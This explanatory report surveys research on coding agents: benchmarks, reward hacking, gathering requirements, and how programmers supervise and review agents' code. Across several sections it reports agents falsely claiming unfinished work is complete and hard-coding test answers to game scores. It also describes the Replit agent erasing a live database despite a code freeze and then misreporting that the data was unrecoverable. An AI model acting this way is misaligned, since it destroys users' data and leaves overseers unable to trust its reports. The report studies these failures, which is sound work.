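This evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison because people may have given the agents different work from what they did themselves, such as web pages that take input from strangers. That could explain some of the difference. The dataset also predates the leading models of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether those models write safer code.

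Automatic security checks can find some flaws that ordinary tests miss. The code-hosting site GitHub now scans agents' changes for known dangerous patterns, vulnerable libraries and exposed passwords before the pull request is final. GitHub says these checks have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities from its own agent since 2025. The checks work best on known kinds of flaws. They may miss a rule that lets one customer cancel another's order, because the code can look ordinary.

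### Programs that only look finished

A coding agent can also deliver a program that resembles the one requested but doesn't do the job. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 25 commissions to build or improve an agent, a program that uses a language model for some recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. Ten commissions were for a complete new program, ten were for new features in an existing one, and five were for a higher score on an existing benchmark. For the first 20, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases to try its work on. The researchers then ran the finished program on six cases the agent had never seen.

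The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek models and a small Qwen model. The best model averaged 19 points out of 100 on new programs and 32 on added features. Eleven of the new programs scored at least 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. One of these programs simply contained the answers to its two example cases.

Of 270 traced runs of new programs on unseen cases, 58% failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. The source code gave little sign of which programs would fail. When a language model graded it, programs that scored zero in use got 44 points on average and the others got 46, excluding the weak Qwen model. Some failures produced no errors. One agent added a feature for documenting changes that left four of its five required sections empty in every case, and the agent reported that the work was complete.

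Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of what they had done. In nine of 61 reports, the agent claimed success and described something as finished when, according to the records, it was not. The records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted a partial failure. Programmers therefore have more reason to trust an agent when it says something is missing than when it says everything works.

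These scores have no human baseline. A freelancer given the same long requirements and only two examples might also miss a good deal, although few would deliver a program they had never seen run. The models are a generation behind the best of December 2026, and their results vary a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33, 33 and 91 on three attempts at the same task. The finished programs still scored much higher on the examples (70 points) than on unseen cases (32) when they were given two and a half times as long for each case and a slightly different requirement.

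### Reward hacking

Some of these failures come from how developers train models. When reinforcement learning uses tests to score code, a model gets the same reward for solving the problem as for passing the tests without solving it. In the shop example, an agent could pass the new test by writing code that accepts the exact text "SPRING10 ", including the trailing space, and fixes nothing else.

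Harder tasks make this worse. Suppose that, in 100 attempts at an easy task, 40 solve it and two pass the tests without solving it. Training then reinforces 42 attempts, about 5% of which are hacks. If only one attempt in 100 solves a hard task and two still pass without solving it, two thirds of the reinforced attempts are hacks. A laboratory therefore needs better tests to train models on difficult work than on easy work.

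Code that passes its tests can look overfitted, meaning that it works on the examples its author saw and on little else. In one AgentSWE assignment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to improve an agent's score on a benchmark of office-style tasks. It made the agent look for keywords and follow a prepared script for each type of task in the examples. The agent's score rose by 59 points on the examples but fell by 15 on unseen tasks. Programmers who know the test cases are tempted to do the same, but those who will be responsible for the code later have a reason to resist.

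Reward hacking doesn't explain every case of code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use. The duplicated function in the discount example isn't a way of cheating the tests, and neither is a 240-line main function, but training against tests gives a model no reason to avoid either. Better tests would catch more hacks, but code quality needs a separate score.

Keeping the tests secret prevents the crudest hacks, since an agent can't tailor its code to inputs it hasn't seen, but the agent can still find the answer elsewhere. In Senior SWE-Bench, agents repeatedly copied fixes from newer published versions of the software they were supposed to repair, and the organisers removed five tasks from the score, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*. Copying a published fix is often sensible at work, but it's a problem when the score is meant to predict how the agent will handle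 a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

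## What goes wrong when requirements are incomplete and other people are involved?

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the agent a task somebody has already thought through. In many software projects, a large part of the work is finding out what the program should do. The people who know are spread across an organisation, may disagree, and haven't written down everything they know. Agents do much worse under these conditions than on a well-described bug, and giving them the missing information closes only part of the gap.

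### A button for cancelling orders

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for a button that lets customers cancel an order. A programmer could write one in an hour. But the warehouse prints its packing lists at 2 p.m., so an order cancelled at 3 p.m. will go out anyway. The accountant has to keep the invoice for a cancelled order and issue a credit note. Customer service staff let regular customers cancel by phone until the next morning, though the warehouse manager thinks they stopped doing this last year. None of this is in the request, and the owner may not know all of it.

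When requirements are incomplete, the programmer has to work out whom to ask, notice when answers conflict, and get somebody to choose between them. Fred Brooks had this kind of work in mind when he wrote in 1986 that deciding what to build is the hardest part of building software.

Requirements also change, because people often realise what they want only when they see a first version. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) reports that 41% of turns in SWE-chat, the Stanford collection of real sessions with coding agents, were pushback against what the agent had done. That figure probably includes both objections to the agents' mistakes and requests from users who had changed their minds.

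### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build an understanding of the program, which he called a theory, and that the code and documentation matter less. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the program is the way it is. They can also see how to fit a new demand into the existing design.

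Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major proposals it ignored features that the design already provided and the documentation discussed at length, and instead suggested patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

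The second group had the relevant facts in writing. Naur thought the group lacked the ability to recognise which existing feature a new demand resembled, and that nobody could reduce this ability to rules. He concluded that a new team can't recover a program's theory from documents alone.

A coding agent starting a session is in a similar position to the second group. It has the files and any notes from earlier sessions, but it didn't take part in the decisions behind them. Irwin complains in Zed's essay that language models can't maintain clear mental models of what they build, which is close to Naur's point.

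Naur's evidence came from a few projects he knew, though, and all the programmers were human. An agent can read an entire repository and its history in minutes and try out changes to see what breaks, so it might reconstruct more from the text than the second group did. New employees also start without the theory and acquire it by working with people who have it. If Naur was right about what is missing, many of an agent's failures should remain even when it is given all the written requirements, and one recent benchmark includes a test of this.

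### SWE-CoWork

A team led by Xinping Lei published SWE-CoWork on 15 November 2026. It puts an agent to work in a simulated software company with project boards and half-finished work that other people have handed over. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, across 11 programming languages. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered requirements, some of which conflict.

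Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best of the 11 models the team tested, according to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026). They passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, or eight at most. These two models shared the top of Epoch's capabilities index in October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken them, so SWE-CoWork's best scores come from models slightly behind the current leaders.

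Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. In the cancellation example, an agent might ask the warehouse manager whether customers can cancel a packed order, get a clear no, and never ask what time packing starts.

Agents also failed to act on requirements they had learned about. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in AgentSWE, where reports of success were less reliable than reports of failure. False reports of success do more harm in a company, because colleagues plan their own work around them.

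The gap between 63% and 8% could arise because long tasks have several parts that must all be right. If each assignment had five independent parts, and an agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete about 10% of assignments. With six parts, it would complete about 6%.

Lei's team then gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before. By the same arithmetic, a rise from 63% to 79% should have raised the completion rate to between 24% and 31%. With 101 assignments, chance could hide a rise of a few points, but probably not one that large. The extra information must mostly have improved assignments that still had other faults.

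This is roughly what we would expect if Naur is right, but it doesn't confirm his argument. An agent that knew everything about a project could still make one mistake in a large change, for the same reasons that long tasks are hard in general. Four days later, the payments company Stripe published a benchmark in which agents connected software to its payment system, and the results were similar. Faisal reports that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. So missing information from colleagues probably isn't the only reason agents leave work unfinished.

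A change that passes 63% of its tests can still be very useful to a programmer who knows the project, since finishing it may take much less time than starting from scratch. But if a company released such changes without checking them, more than nine in ten would be unfinished.

### When the user reveals the task bit by bit

SWE-CoWork's agents have to search for requirements. But users often give an agent requirements one message at a time, while still deciding what they want. Brehme and colleagues built SWE-DIVE to test agents in this situation, using tasks from existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

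A language model plays the user. It receives the full task and a correct solution, divides the work into smaller requests, and passes them to the agent one at a time. It sees each reply and the agent's code changes, so it can correct mistakes, answer questions or move on. A second model checks that each message is clear and sticks to the original task before the agent receives it. The conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or reaches a limit on turns, and the benchmark's own tests then score the result.

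The simulated user plays one of three characters based on behaviour in SWE-chat. An "expert nitpicker" knows what they want and makes small, precise corrections. A "vague requester" gives broad instructions and leaves the details to the agent. A "mind changer" reverses the goal partway through.

In one example, the agent had to fix a bug in astropy. When it received the whole description at once, it solved the problem by changing a single line. The nitpicker's version took four turns, during which the simulated user noticed that the agent had put code in the wrong file and left in an unrelated change. The agent corrected both. With the vague requester, the agent fixed the bug but also rewrote much of the surrounding code, and ten tests that had passed before now failed. It succeeded with the mind changer, who in this case only switched to a different way of making the repair.

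The vague requests seem to have caused damage because they left the agent free to change more than it needed to. Each unnecessary change could break something, and a user who can't describe precisely what they want may also be less likely to notice when it does.

Brehme and colleagues have tried only 11 tasks so far, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. The agent got the target tests to pass in two runs with the nitpicker, two with the mind changer and one with the vague requester. A difference of one run is too small to show which kind of user is harder to work for. The leading models of December 2026 might also handle all three well. The pilot is therefore more useful for showing how a vague request can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

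### When somebody else is changing the code

Colleagues also change the code itself, and the copy of a file in an agent's prompt doesn't update when they do. If a programmer renames a function while an agent is working on the shop's checkout page, the agent may keep using the old name or overwrite the programmer's edit with its own version of the file.

*SWE-Touch* tests agents in projects where the user also edits the code. To handle these edits, an agent has to notice them, reconcile them with its own work, and retest the affected parts. *SWE-Touch* concludes that current models largely lack these abilities.

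A harness can keep an agent from overwriting a programmer's edit by blocking saves to any file that has changed since the agent last read it. The agent then has to look at the edit, but it must still work out why the programmer made it and whether other parts of its plan should change.

Coordination gets harder when both parties are agents. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same library. Each feature can be built without the other, but the changes may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other. They succeed only if the combined code meets the requirements for both features. Success was 30% lower than when one agent did both jobs. The drop appeared at every level of difficulty, so it wasn't confined to tasks that were already too hard for one agent.

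That comparison is fairly convincing because the total amount of coding was the same. The agents could evidently write much of the code, but dividing the work added a problem that a single agent didn't have. CooperBench dates from January 2026, though, several generations of models ago, so the size of the drop may be quite different now.

Some conflicts are hard to see even after both agents have finished. Suppose one agent changes the shop's code to store prices in cents, so that 50 euros becomes 5,000. A second agent, working from the old code, adds a page that offers free delivery when the total is 50 or more. The agents edited different files, so the version-control software combines their work without reporting a conflict. Each change passes its tests when run separately, but the combined code offers free delivery on any order of 50 cents or more.

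*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies failures of this kind by combining changes that agents made in parallel and running hidden tests on the result. It compares agents working from out-of-date information with agents that can see the others' completed changes. Completed changes are rarely available in practice, since the point of working in parallel is to start before the others have finished. Agents could more realistically exchange plans and unfinished work, but the study leaves open whether that helps. CooperBench provides weak evidence that it might not, because its agents could talk to each other and still interfered with each other's work.

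### Work that no test can score

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, someone often has to choose between options that all look reasonable. The shop could repair its ordering system or replace it, and it might take two years to find out which was better. METR added a few tasks that depend on this kind of judgment in its November 2026 update, in which leading models reached a time horizon of about a working week.

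In one of them, models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models may be improving, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Yet METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. Perhaps the bar was lower than the standard for actual use, or a borderline design still needed too much work.

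METR has few judgment tasks, and most of the human completion times in its new collection are estimates. Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at such work. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

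Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The models may also have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The code had run and produced numbers, so a test suite might well have passed it. An experienced researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing before drawing any conclusions.

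Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style, but it put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in the November test that Hong reported, so very high scores on ordinary benchmarks still didn't mean a model could do the work unsupervised.

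Epoch has already removed a basic chart-making task from its list because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now automate part of that work. Hong and colleagues expect models to take over other tasks in the same way, each when the model's work becomes good enough to use without repair. Until then, a rise from 40% to 65% may save a reviewer a good deal of time without removing the need for one.

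### How far to trust simulated colleagues

Nearly all the evidence about working with other people comes from tests in which a language model simulates the people. This makes the tests cheap and repeatable, but simulated colleagues may be easier or harder to work with than real ones.

Simulated people are easier to deal with than real ones in that they are always available and somebody has written down exactly what each of them knows. A real accountant may be on holiday, misremember a rule, or have no opinion until somebody asks. SWE-DIVE's simulated user has especially good information, since it is given the correct solution and every change the agent makes. It can tell the agent when code is in the wrong file, which few real clients could do.

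But a real colleague might also be more helpful than a simulated one. The warehouse manager who hears about a cancellation button may mention the two o'clock packing lists without being asked. If a simulated colleague only answers the questions it is asked, an agent that asks too few will look worse in the simulation than it would in an office. Real colleagues also get to know each other, so the tenth conversation takes less effort than the first.

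*Lost in Simulation*, a study that *UserSWE* (2026) cites, calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents. Modeling them on what real users did might make them more reliable, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) attempts this with recorded sessions. But each user message in a recording responds to what one particular agent did. If a new agent does something else, the simulator has to guess how the person would have reacted.

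Models sometimes write the requirements too. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to prepare AgentSWE's requirement documents, test cases and scoring criteria from existing systems. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have followed the requirements more easily because they were written in its own style. If so, its scores in AgentSWE, though low, overstate how well it would do with requirements written by others.

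SWE-CoWork's 8% is also hard to interpret because Faisal gives no score for human programmers. Even with clear instructions, METR's professionals succeeded on only about half of its tasks at the 1.5-hour mark. A contractor who joined a company of 26 strangers might well miss a requirement in most assignments on the first try, but in a real company the contractor would then get a complaint, fix the fault and remember the lesson. SWE-CoWork is therefore stronger evidence that agents can't close assignments alone than that people could under the same conditions. Its researchers also caution that a simulated company can't establish how often agents would fail in a live one.

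Eleven tasks is also a small sample. If Epoch's tasks were a random sample of its work, a model that failed all 11 could still be good enough for up to about 24% of that work, at 95% confidence. They weren't quite random, because Epoch had removed the task that Fable 5.1 could do. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also means that a list of failures will look much the same from year to year, even if models have taken over many tasks in between.

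These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the overall pattern. Epoch used real work and real judges, and METR's staff scored designs that they might have used. Neither test relied on a simulated colleague, and in both, agents produced work that the people responsible wouldn't accept as it stood. But those tests measured judgment, whereas the evidence that agents are bad at getting requirements from colleagues still comes almost entirely from simulations.

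### Would more context help?

Lack of information isn't the only reason agents fail, so connecting them to every document, message and meeting transcript would prevent some failures but not all. The 16-point gain in SWE-CoWork is substantial, and an agent that could read the shop's emails might discover the packing lists without asking anybody.

However, agents that had the information often failed to use it. The agents in SWE-CoWork left assignments unfinished even when they had the complete requirements. The agents in AgentSWE started with written requirements but delivered programs that crashed on new cases. Fable 5.1 also had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts. Adding more text can make matters worse. Chroma found that models became less reliable as their input grew, and the packing lists are easy to overlook among 10,000 emails.

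The remaining failures probably have several causes, and some look easier to fix than others. An agent that reports a requirement as finished when its test fails needs better checking, not a larger archive, and developers can train for that or build it into the harness. Getting an agent to ask questions it would otherwise miss is harder, because it must first suspect that something is missing. Naur would have expected this to be the lasting problem, since the person with the theory is the one who knows that cancellations affect the warehouse.

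Naur may be wrong about agents. They could keep notes for months, take part in the discussions where people make decisions, and build a record of why the program is the way it is. He doubted that any text could hold a theory, but he was writing about documents that people read once and then had to apply from memory. A good test would be to leave one agent in charge of a system for a year and compare its changes with those of an equally capable agent that had only the files.

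Some gaps would remain however well informed the programmer was. In the delivery example, no document records whether express delivery should be free at 50 euros, because nobody at the shop had considered it. Even with access to every file, an agent or a human programmer would have to ask the owner or guess.

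## How do programmers supervise coding agents, and does it work?

Programmers supervise coding agents by agreeing on the task beforehand, limiting what the agent can access, and checking what it produces. This catches many mistakes, but checking takes time, and agents now produce code faster than people can read it. Companies have responded by reading less of the code and leaving more of the checking to other programs, which also make mistakes.

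### From the request to the live system

Suppose a programmer at the online shop uses an agent to build the button for cancelling orders. To supervise it, the programmer starts with a specification that lets customers cancel until the warehouse prints its packing lists at 2 p.m. The agent then proposes a plan that would delete cancelled orders, and the programmer notices the problem, because the accountant has to keep the invoices. Correcting the plan takes a minute, while finding the mistake later in twelve changed files might take an hour.

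The programmer also sets the agent's permissions so that it can edit files and use a test database but can't reach real customers' orders. The harness runs the test suite and a security scan. The programmer then reads the change, tries the button on a private copy of the site, and releases it to 5% of customers. If failed refunds rise the next day, the shop can withdraw the button before everybody has it.

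These steps catch different mistakes. Tests are unlikely to reveal that the programmer got the warehouse's deadline wrong. Watching the live system can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only after some customers have run into it.

### What experienced developers do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, conducted in July and August 2025. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. When an agent went wrong partway through, some found it easier to stop it, rewrite the request and start again than to correct it.

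The developers reviewed code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Many programmers used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed the plan they approved, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the change for anything odd. Some also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

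Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably see these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can inspect everything an agent does, but some are riskier than others. Relying on tests is risky because, as METR found, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed them. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably worse, because developers stop checking its work where they are least able to notice a mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues' study is small and describes the agents of mid-2025. Today's agents handle longer tasks, so developers may now have more reason to watch them work.

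### How often should an agent ask?

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports the concerns of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all of whom had programmed for at least eight years. The most common fear, shared by 13 of them, was that subtle bugs would get through review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code, ten about security flaws, and nine about agents working from outdated or incorrect information.

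Eleven users wanted the agent to consult them at key milestones, and two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected came up. So most of these users wanted to stay involved, but few wanted to approve every step.

Hedwig is an experimental agent that adjusts how often it consults a developer based on what that developer has previously approved or refused. Shukla and colleagues compared it with Claude Code on two small tasks, using an invented developer who wanted to approve any change to the program's public functions. A language model used as a judge classified four of the 11 edits as needing approval. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code asked about only two of the four, although its instruction file explicitly covered the ones it missed. With another invented developer, who was happy to leave routine changes to the agent, Claude Code correctly never asked, while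 Hedwig asked four times unnecessarily.

The test ran each agent only once and used an invented history of approvals, so it can't establish which agent is better. It does illustrate why a written instruction is a weak safeguard, since the model can fail to follow it.

### Instructions and permissions

A permission is stronger than an instruction because the harness or the database enforces it regardless of what the model outputs. This matters most when an agent can access live data.

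The best-known case, which Dhanorkar and colleagues also mention, involved an agent from Replit, a company that provides online programming tools. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

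The agent was able to delete the data because it could run database commands without a person's approval, and Replit did not yet keep the development database separate from the live one. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company would separate the two databases automatically.

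The deletion happened while the agent was working, before there was a finished change to read, so careful code review would not have prevented it. Separate databases would have, even if the agent had ignored every instruction. But limits on access can fail too, as when OpenAI agents left their assigned task and attacked an outside platform in July 2026.

### When agents write ten times as much code

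Suppose a team writes 2,000 lines of code a day and reads 500 lines an hour, so reviewing a day's code takes four hours. With agents, the team produces 20,000 lines a day, which would take 40 hours to read. If it still has only four hours a day for review, it can read a tenth of the code and release the rest unread. Or it can read everything before release, but then it still releases only 2,000 lines a day, and the backlog of unread code grows by 18,000 lines a day. After a five-day week, the backlog would take 45 working days to clear.

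Reading faster or hiring more reviewers increases the share of code a team can read only in proportion to the added speed or staff. If a team can read a tenth of its code in four hours a day, doubling its reviewing time to eight hours lets it read a fifth.

A team can also choose which changes to review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) uses simple features, such as file types and the size of a change, to predict which of 33,707 pull requests from agents would take the most work to review. A team that reviewed only the 20% with the highest predicted effort would catch 69% of the demanding ones, compared with 20% if it chose at random. However, a change that is easy to review can still be dangerous. Replacing `>` with `>=` in the shop's delivery rule is a one-character edit that affects what customers pay.

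The limit on how much a programmer can review is already a practical problem. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making documents accessible that Davis built in about 20 weeks, usually with six to eight agents working in parallel. The agents saved about 200 sets of changes a day, so reviewing each set for five minutes would have taken almost 17 hours a day.

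Davis could not review it all, and quality fell as the system grew. The project came to depend on automatic checks and explicit descriptions of how the system should work. By the end, it had about 540,000 lines of product code and 1.6 million lines of tests, documentation and other supporting material. The checks caught six cases of one known type of fault, which did not recur in the next 56 features. There was no comparison project, though, so we can't tell how much of the supporting material was necessary. Somebody also has to make sure the checks are right.

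### How far has review fallen behind?

The best measurements of the backlog come from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

The company roughly reached the goal after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table applies the company's percentages to a starting point of 100 pull requests.

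| | Early 2025 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. AI reviewers checked much of what people didn't, and the share of pull requests they looked at grew from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

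The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers replaced it well. But these measures only capture faults that somebody has noticed. They would miss an undiscovered security hole or a design that will be hard to change next year. So the study shows no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out a gradual decline.

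Reviewers elsewhere also report having trouble keeping up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who had reviewed code before AI-written changes became common, 56% found it harder to keep up than before and 22% found it easier. In the same group, 47% said they now fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often, while 19% said this happened less often. One developer said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

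People who used AI to help review code had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't, although most believed it had made their reviews better and faster. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit. When respondents chose the most helpful remedies that didn't depend on AI reviewers, they most often chose having authors check their own changes before asking a colleague to review them.

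Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, have started turning contributions away. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026, according to company figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers.

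Treude and Baltes also explain why some backlog figures may mislead. Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review, based on the comments and approvals on pull requests. But some developers at Zed now review changes inside their conversations with agents, which leaves no comments or approvals on the pull request. The reported share of unreviewed changes could therefore rise even if people were reading every change.

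### Do reviewers become less careful?

People may also check less thoroughly as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

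Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Agents improved during 2025, so the reviewers may have been right to trust them more.

Projects also seem to skip reviews selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at public projects that merge some changes without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The overall share of agents' changes that went unreviewed also fell over time. This looks more like an effort to focus limited attention on the riskiest changes than like general carelessness.

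### When agents write the code and review it

The untrained operator in Ferris and Bonilla's healthcare case could not realistically supervise by reading the code. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed it in a fresh session without seeing the first agent's conversation. The operator sometimes had other agents run wider audits, and for difficult decisions asked models from several companies the same question separately.

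The operator kept a few important decisions: what to build, whether to accept the proposed approach, which lessons the agents should carry into later sessions, and whether to release a change after trying it on a private copy of the system. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from live data, so a mistake like Replit's would have been much harder to make.

When a reviewing agent or an incident exposed a real fault, the coding agent fixed it, looked for similar ones elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. To check a test, the operator recreated the fault on purpose and made sure that the test failed. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the accumulated checks with four public lists of security concerns and rules, which nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 applicable items. That is good coverage for an untrained operator,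 but a check that covers an item may still miss an attack.

The worst failures involved things the operator couldn't see directly. These included the monitors that didn't check whether a backup was usable and an audit that stopped running without reporting an error. Another monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure. Because it had permission to act on its own findings, it repeatedly triggered an automatic repair, which caused an outage and disrupted the business.

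A person can evidently direct the building of a working system without reading its code, as long as they can judge the results. The operator could see whether a booking page worked, but a backup needs a more direct test, such as restoring it on a spare computer. The case doesn't establish that the system was secure. Ferris and Bonilla don't compare it with one that a trained programmer had reviewed, or report what share of the faults the reviewing agents caught.

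### When does a second model help?

A second reviewer helps most when it misses different faults from the first. Two reviewers that each catch 60% of faults will together catch 84% (1 − 0.4²) if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they always miss the same faults.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Two models can also make the same mistake because they were given the same faulty request. If the shop's specification leaves out the packing lists, the agent that writes the cancellation button and the one that reviews it may both assume that customers can cancel until the parcel leaves.

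In Song's own experiment, models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment is small and some records of Claude's reviews are incomplete, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

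A weaker reviewer can do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewing model then read each solution without running it and produced a final version.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
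| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's solutions and broke five. Even so, Claude, the stronger model in this experiment, did slightly better writing the code alone than GPT-5.5 did with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

The reviewers in this experiment could replace a correct solution without testing the new one. In ordinary work, a reviewing agent can leave comments instead of replacing the code, or it can run the tests. Either would prevent some correct solutions from being replaced with wrong ones, though the comments still take time to check. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least half the time, and 53% said the reviewers' comments were too long or complicated at least that often.

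### What can a proof guarantee?

A proof can cover every input to a program, not just the few in a test suite. The programmer states exactly what the program must do, in a language such as Lean, and a person or an agent writes a proof that the code does it. The agent can be unreliable because a small, trusted checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

This could make the reading problem much easier, since a person might read 20 lines of specification instead of 2,000 lines of code. Compilers offer a precedent. Ferris and Bonilla point out that when compilers made it impractical to inspect every machine instruction, engineers relied on other assurances, including test suites and, eventually, compilers that had been proved correct.

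But the proof guarantees only what the specification states. Suppose the shop's specification requires free delivery for every order of 50 euros or more. A program that makes all deliveries free satisfies it. The programmer has to add that smaller orders cost 4.90 euros to deliver, and then decide whether the 50 euros include tax and whether the threshold applies before or after discounts. The checker can't make these decisions, because each possible answer gives a consistent specification.

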